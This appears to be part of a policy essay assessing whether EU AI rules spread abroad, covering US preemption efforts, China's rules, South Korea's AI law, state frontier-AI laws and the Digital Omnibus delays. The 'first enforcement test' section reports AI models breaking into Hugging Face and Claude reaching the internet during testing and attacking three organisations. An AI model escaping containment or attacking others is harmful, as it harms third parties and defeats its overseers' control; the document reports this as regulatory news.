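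By June the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for federal laws on children's safety online, digital imitations of real people and age verification, according to Stan (2026) in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*. The same month two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, as Kelley (2026) notes in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a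 year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Such audits would be closer to the EU's duties for the most capable models than to the voluntary principles that Bradford criticised in 2023.

Meanwhile, the states kept legislating, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June. The dispute continued at the end of November, when the privacy group EPIC argued that no president or agency could erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

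The administration has been openly hostile towards Europe. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the United States, along with four people from organisations that work against disinformation. Velliet also lists threats of tariffs, export controls and restricted access to the American market. Much of the quarrel concerns EU rules on social media, which American officials describe as censorship, but the pressure extends to AI regulation.

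Bradford's 2023 essay gave three reasons to expect the United States to move closer to Europe. First, Americans increasingly wanted regulation. The Senate vote and the state laws show that she was right, but this demand has so far produced more law in the states than in Washington. Second, she expected American officials to seek joint standards because EU rules would otherwise reach American companies without American input. The Trump administration evidently shares her view of how far those rules reach, but it has responded by trying to weaken them. Third, she pointed to a shared worry about China, but Trump has used the race with China to argue for freeing AI companies from rules, a possibility her essay left open. Tuchtfeld calls the failure of the hoped-for alignment "a painful reminder" of what had still seemed possible two years earlier.

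The market-driven label fits fairly well on the trade-off that Bradford cares about most. When protection from AI's risks conflicted with developers' freedom, the Trump administration usually chose the developers. It has respected companies' freedom less when they displeased it politically. Shortly before becoming chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, Brendan Carr threatened Meta, Google, Microsoft and Apple with the loss of their legal protection for what users post, to change how they moderate content. According to Velliet, the threat worked. Trump also ordered that AI used by the government be free of "woke" bias, although that is milder, since any customer may decide what to buy. Tuchtfeld sees the alliance between Trump and the tech companies as "an odd variant" of the state-driven model, one that works less through legal commands than through companies guessing what the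 president wants. Huq's account, in which officials and companies trade favours, explains this better than Bradford's does. It is less able to explain the 99–1 vote, in which nearly every senator opposed something that OpenAI, Google and Meta had supported.

### China since 2023

China's final rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. They are binding and still require generated content to uphold "socialist core values". But the regulator softened the April draft considerably. It exempted research and systems not offered to the public in mainland China, and dropped the three-month deadline for retraining a model that produced forbidden content. Only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people now need security assessments. Since September 2025, further rules have required labels on AI-generated content. The government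 relaxed its demands on developers but kept control over what the public can read, and this way of resolving the trade-off fits Bradford's state-driven model.

China still works abroad mainly through infrastructure and technical standards. Huq reports that China has signed agreements with 140 countries since 2016 under its Belt and Road investment programme, but he is unsure whether these give Beijing influence over other countries' domestic policies. China has also begun to compete more openly over international rules. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and his government released a plan for global AI governance. The plan emphasises the United Nations, open-source technology and help for developing countries. It is aimed at governments that feel left out of Western rule-making, and it does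 not require them to adopt Chinese censorship.

Later developments have weakened Bradford's claim that censorship holds back Chinese generative AI. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released open-weight models that are strong at programming. The leading American companies' closed models remain some months ahead, but censorship is a doubtful explanation for that gap, because a model does not need uncensored political writing to learn to program. American restrictions on chip exports are a more obvious explanation. Censorship may still make Chinese chatbots worse at discussing politics or history, which coding tests would not reveal.

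The success of these models supports Bradford's essay less well than it supports her remark to Hendrix in October 2023 that a country can innovate without being free. Their success does not mean that other governments will copy China's rules, because a company in Nairobi or Berlin can download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers without its government adopting any Chinese law.

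## Have companies and governments followed Europe?

In August 2025 Bradford returned to her argument in a New York Times article, which The Salt Lake Tribune also ran under the title *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him*. She wrote that South Korea had passed "a version of the A.I. Act" and that Australia, Brazil, Canada and India were working on their own AI laws. South Korea is her best example, although its law is much milder than the European one.

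### Laws that resemble the AI Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, making the country the second jurisdiction, after the EU, with a comprehensive AI law, according to Yoo (2026), *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*. The EU's AI Act partly inspired the Korean law (Yoo, 2026, *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one*). Both single out sensitive uses, which the Korean act calls "high-impact". These include healthcare and nuclear safety, and companies must keep such systems under human oversight and label generative AI, according to Ynetnews (2026), *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. The Korean act also sets separate safety duties for the most advanced models (Eichen, *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*).

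Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, notes that the Korean law bans nothing, and that developers of high-impact systems file a risk review with the science ministry but need no outside audit or long technical file. Fines are capped at 30 million won, about $20,000, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (Kim, 2026), published by ZDNet Korea, reported that by November 2026 critics were complaining that the law did not make clear who owed which duties. South Korea borrowed the EU's categories, so this is a weak de jure Brussels effect.

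The other supposed copies have had more trouble. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024 that sorts AI into excessive, high and lower risk, much as the AI Act does. Bologa reports that industry had weakened some of the bill's high-risk provisions before it reached the lower house. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated "high-impact" systems. It died in January 2025, when the prime minister prorogued Parliament, although Bologa later described it as unfinished. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on high-risk systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It requires developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but has no bans and no rules for general-purpose models. In 2025 the legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 2026.

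Bologa found that few other countries had followed the EU. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan preferred lighter rules. Peru has two AI laws that resemble the EU's, though analysts doubt that it can enforce them. Norway is adopting the AI Act itself, but as a member of the European Economic Area it normally has to adopt single-market law, so its decision is weak evidence of the Act's appeal.

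*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. It records every provision in their legal texts and policy documents, as of 30 July 2026, on four subjects: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required a developer to evaluate its model. The duties that existed fell mostly on companies that deploy, buy or host AI, often under laws older than the technology.

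The survey records the rules but not their origins, so it doesn't show how many of the sixteen were following Europe. Schwab and colleagues trace the legal concept of "general-purpose AI" to the AI Act. Other governments have adopted the term mainly in strategies and guidance, where a definition has the least effect. None of the other nineteen has yet copied the EU's evaluation duty into binding rules.

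### The American state laws

Three American states have imposed duties on AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and will give them 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law that also takes effect in January 2027 will require annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

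The EU's Code of Practice also calls for a written safety framework and incident reports from developers of the most capable models. But this resemblance is poor evidence of European influence, because the EU and California could both have drawn on the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by May 2024, more than a year before the EU finished the Code. California's legislature debated a forerunner of SB 53 in 2024.

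Better evidence would be a legislator who cites the Code, a definition that matches it, or a company that asks a state to adopt the Code's rules because it already follows them. For example, when Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she said that it built on California's framework. Comparing California's SB 53 with the EU's rules suggests that California did not copy them. Schwab and colleagues cite a finding by Gomez and others that SB 53's central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct counterpart in the EU's rules. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes systemic risk from 10²⁵. The two regimes share some gaps, such as not requiring companies to report near misses. Shared gaps can be a sign of copying, but Schwab and colleagues found the same ones in many other countries, so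 lawmakers may have overlooked the same problems independently.

### What companies have done

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon and the French developer Mistral agreed to sign the Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Bradford writes in The Salt Lake Tribune that Meta accused the EU of overreach and asked the Trump administration for help. She thinks the signatories hope to win users' trust, prevent other regulation and simplify their policies around the world.

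Only the last of those motives would produce a de facto Brussels effect. Signing the Code is a way to show compliance with duties that apply in Europe whether or not a company signs, so it does not show that the company behaves differently elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing arguments about whether signatories will do so. Christoph (2026) argues that AI compliance is easier to divide by market than data protection was. The GDPR made companies rebuild the systems that store and process data, and they then had little reason to keep a weaker version. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that the Code's safety measures concern the model itself, which would be expensive to customise for each market.

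Both could be right about different duties. Companies can limit documentation to Europe, but a dangerous-capability test covers the one model that everybody uses. The leading developers were already running such tests before the Code existed, however, so the tests alone don't show that the Code had an effect outside Europe. Convincing evidence would be a test or safeguard that a company introduced because of the Code and then kept for users in other countries.

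Bradford's examples of worldwide compliance, Apple and Microsoft, concern the GDPR. For the AI Act, the most hopeful figures come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined what almost 3,000 companies disclose about their use of AI. Nearly half of those that cite the Act have headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States, according to The Brussels Times' opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) goes further, saying that nearly half have no legal obligation to follow the Act. But being based outside the EU does not exempt a company, because an American company that sells a high-risk system in Germany will have to comply. A company may also cite a law only to warn investors about it.

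*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of what AI companies write in their privacy policies. The researchers used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to collect 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supporting documents from 11 developers in the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel. For Google and Meta, they used only the documents specific to AI. A program compared each version with the next and found 3,463 edited sentences, which two of the researchers sorted by hand. The team also compared the timing of the edits with 18 product launches and regulatory actions.

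The GDPR's vocabulary was common among the developers. Five, including China's DeepSeek, named a "data controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides how personal data are used, and several had changed "personal information" to "personal data". Only Mistral, a European company, referred to the AI Act. Tao and colleagues conclude that the GDPR's Brussels effect has lasted and that the AI Act has left "only faint traces".

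The first conclusion needs some qualification because many of the European provisions apply only to Europeans. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, and in February 2025 xAI moved its section on European rights into an addendum. Both companies therefore treat Europeans differently from other users, even where the vocabulary is the same. The finding about the AI Act is weaker than it looks, because the documents run only to August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, and one would not expect a privacy policy to cover safety tests or high-risk systems. The study also found that policies tended to change after a regulator acted against a particular company. For example, OpenAI added explanations of its legal grounds for using data a month after Italy blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. If the AI Act works in the same way, its effects may not show until the Commission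 has opened some cases.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, three months after Bradford had described Europe as "adamant" that the AI Act was not up for negotiation. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It moved three dates:

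| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The sixteen-month delay also means that more high-risk systems will be exempt even after it ends. If a company has sold at least one unit of a system before the new date, it can generally keep selling that design without meeting the requirements until it makes a significant change.

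Other parts of the regulation make the AI Act stricter. It bans AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. It also gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The law firm Lewis Silkin called the original proposal "calibration, not capitulation". Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), by a critic who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

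The dates matter for the Brussels effect, though, because until December 2027 a company does not have to build a compliant hiring system even for Europe, so it has no European version to sell elsewhere. Foreign legislators also cannot yet see whether the high-risk rules work or what they cost. South Korea's duties for high-impact systems have applied since January 2026, almost two years ahead of the European rules that helped inspire them. Funcas, a Spanish research foundation, warned in *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) that postponement would weaken the EU's power to set standards. The best argument for waiting is that companies can hardly export requirements whose technical standards do not exist. Perugini notes in *Europe's regulatory double bind* that none of the standards had received official recognition by June 2026.

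### The first enforcement test

The earlier bans and the duties for general-purpose models still apply. The rules on chatbot disclosure and deepfake labels took effect on 2 August 2026. On the same day the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

Its first test involves two American companies. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing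 the companies' replies.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out in October that the AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks. If the Commission won that argument, the effects would reach well beyond Europe, because a developer cannot easily contain its test agents for Europeans only, and better containment in its laboratories would protect everyone.

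### Is Europe losing its influence?

Kevin Allison and Venesa Rugova, also writing for CEPA, see the Digital Omnibus as a sign that a "Washington Pull" is replacing the Brussels effect. When the Commission published the proposal, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European officials that it did not go far enough. He made relief from steel and aluminium tariffs conditional on further changes to EU digital rules.

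Perugini argues that Europe now suffers consequences whether or not it enforces its rules. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, and the next day President Trump announced a trade investigation that could end in tariffs. But the AI Act's delay also had domestic causes, and Perugini concedes that public sources do not show how much American pressure contributed. The Google fine is evidence that the EU is still enforcing its digital rules.

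In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok puts less weight on Washington. He argues that the Brussels effect was always passive, because it relied on foreign companies wanting access to the European market. Governments now subsidise AI, restrict exports and want models trained on their own languages and cultures, and Europe's large market gives it less influence over these policies. Mok recommends a "Brussels Agenda", in which Europe would actively promote its values and defend international bodies where companies and civil society have a voice alongside governments. His argument is a sensible account of why other governments might not copy the AI Act, but it explains less about what OpenAI or Google will do, since they still want European customers.

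The Brussels Times article argues, by contrast, that the AI Act's reach and its fines, which are larger than those in most EU technology laws, could make a single worldwide standard the safer and cheaper choice for companies. Christoph and Iradukunda disagree about whether it would be cheaper.

### Does regulation explain why Europe lags?

Much of the pressure to weaken the AI Act comes from the belief that regulation has held back European technology. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave that belief authority in a September 2024 report on European competitiveness. According to The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America*, he partly blamed regulation for Europe missing the digital revolution.

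Bradford disputed this in a 2024 article in the *Northwestern University Law Review* and again in *The Salt Lake Tribune*. She blames the same weaknesses she listed for Hendrix in 2023, such as divided markets and scarce capital, and adds that China also imposes binding rules on its AI developers. She argues that giving in to Trump would make the EU look weak at home and abroad, and that he might not keep his side of any bargain.

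The timing supports Bradford's account of how the gap began, since Google and Amazon were already giants when the GDPR took effect in 2018. It is weaker evidence on whether regulation now makes it harder to catch up. The AI Act could burden European start-ups more than large companies, as Bradford concedes the GDPR did. Draghi and Bradford agree on more than the public argument suggests, since his report also blames divided markets and shortages of capital. They differ mainly on how much regulation adds to the gap.

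ITIF, a Washington think tank that often criticises European technology rules, is more worried about American companies. In ITIF's *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) argues that these companies will bear most of the cost because they supply most of Europe's AI. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese ones receive 0.03%. The Act also bases fines on a company's total sales. AI brought in about $13 billion a year of Microsoft's $282 billion in sales, so a fine could be far larger than its AI business in Europe would suggest. Nagrath fears that these costs will leave American companies with less to invest while their Chinese rivals catch up.

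These figures measure how exposed American companies are, not what compliance has cost them, and most of the high-risk duties that Nagrath describes have not started. They also weaken the complaint that the AI Act handicaps Europe, because a law that falls mainly on American suppliers can hardly explain why European ones are behind. The figures do show how much business American companies would lose by leaving Europe, and the EU's power over them comes from that potential loss. Washington has power over the EU in turn, because Europe would struggle without its American suppliers.
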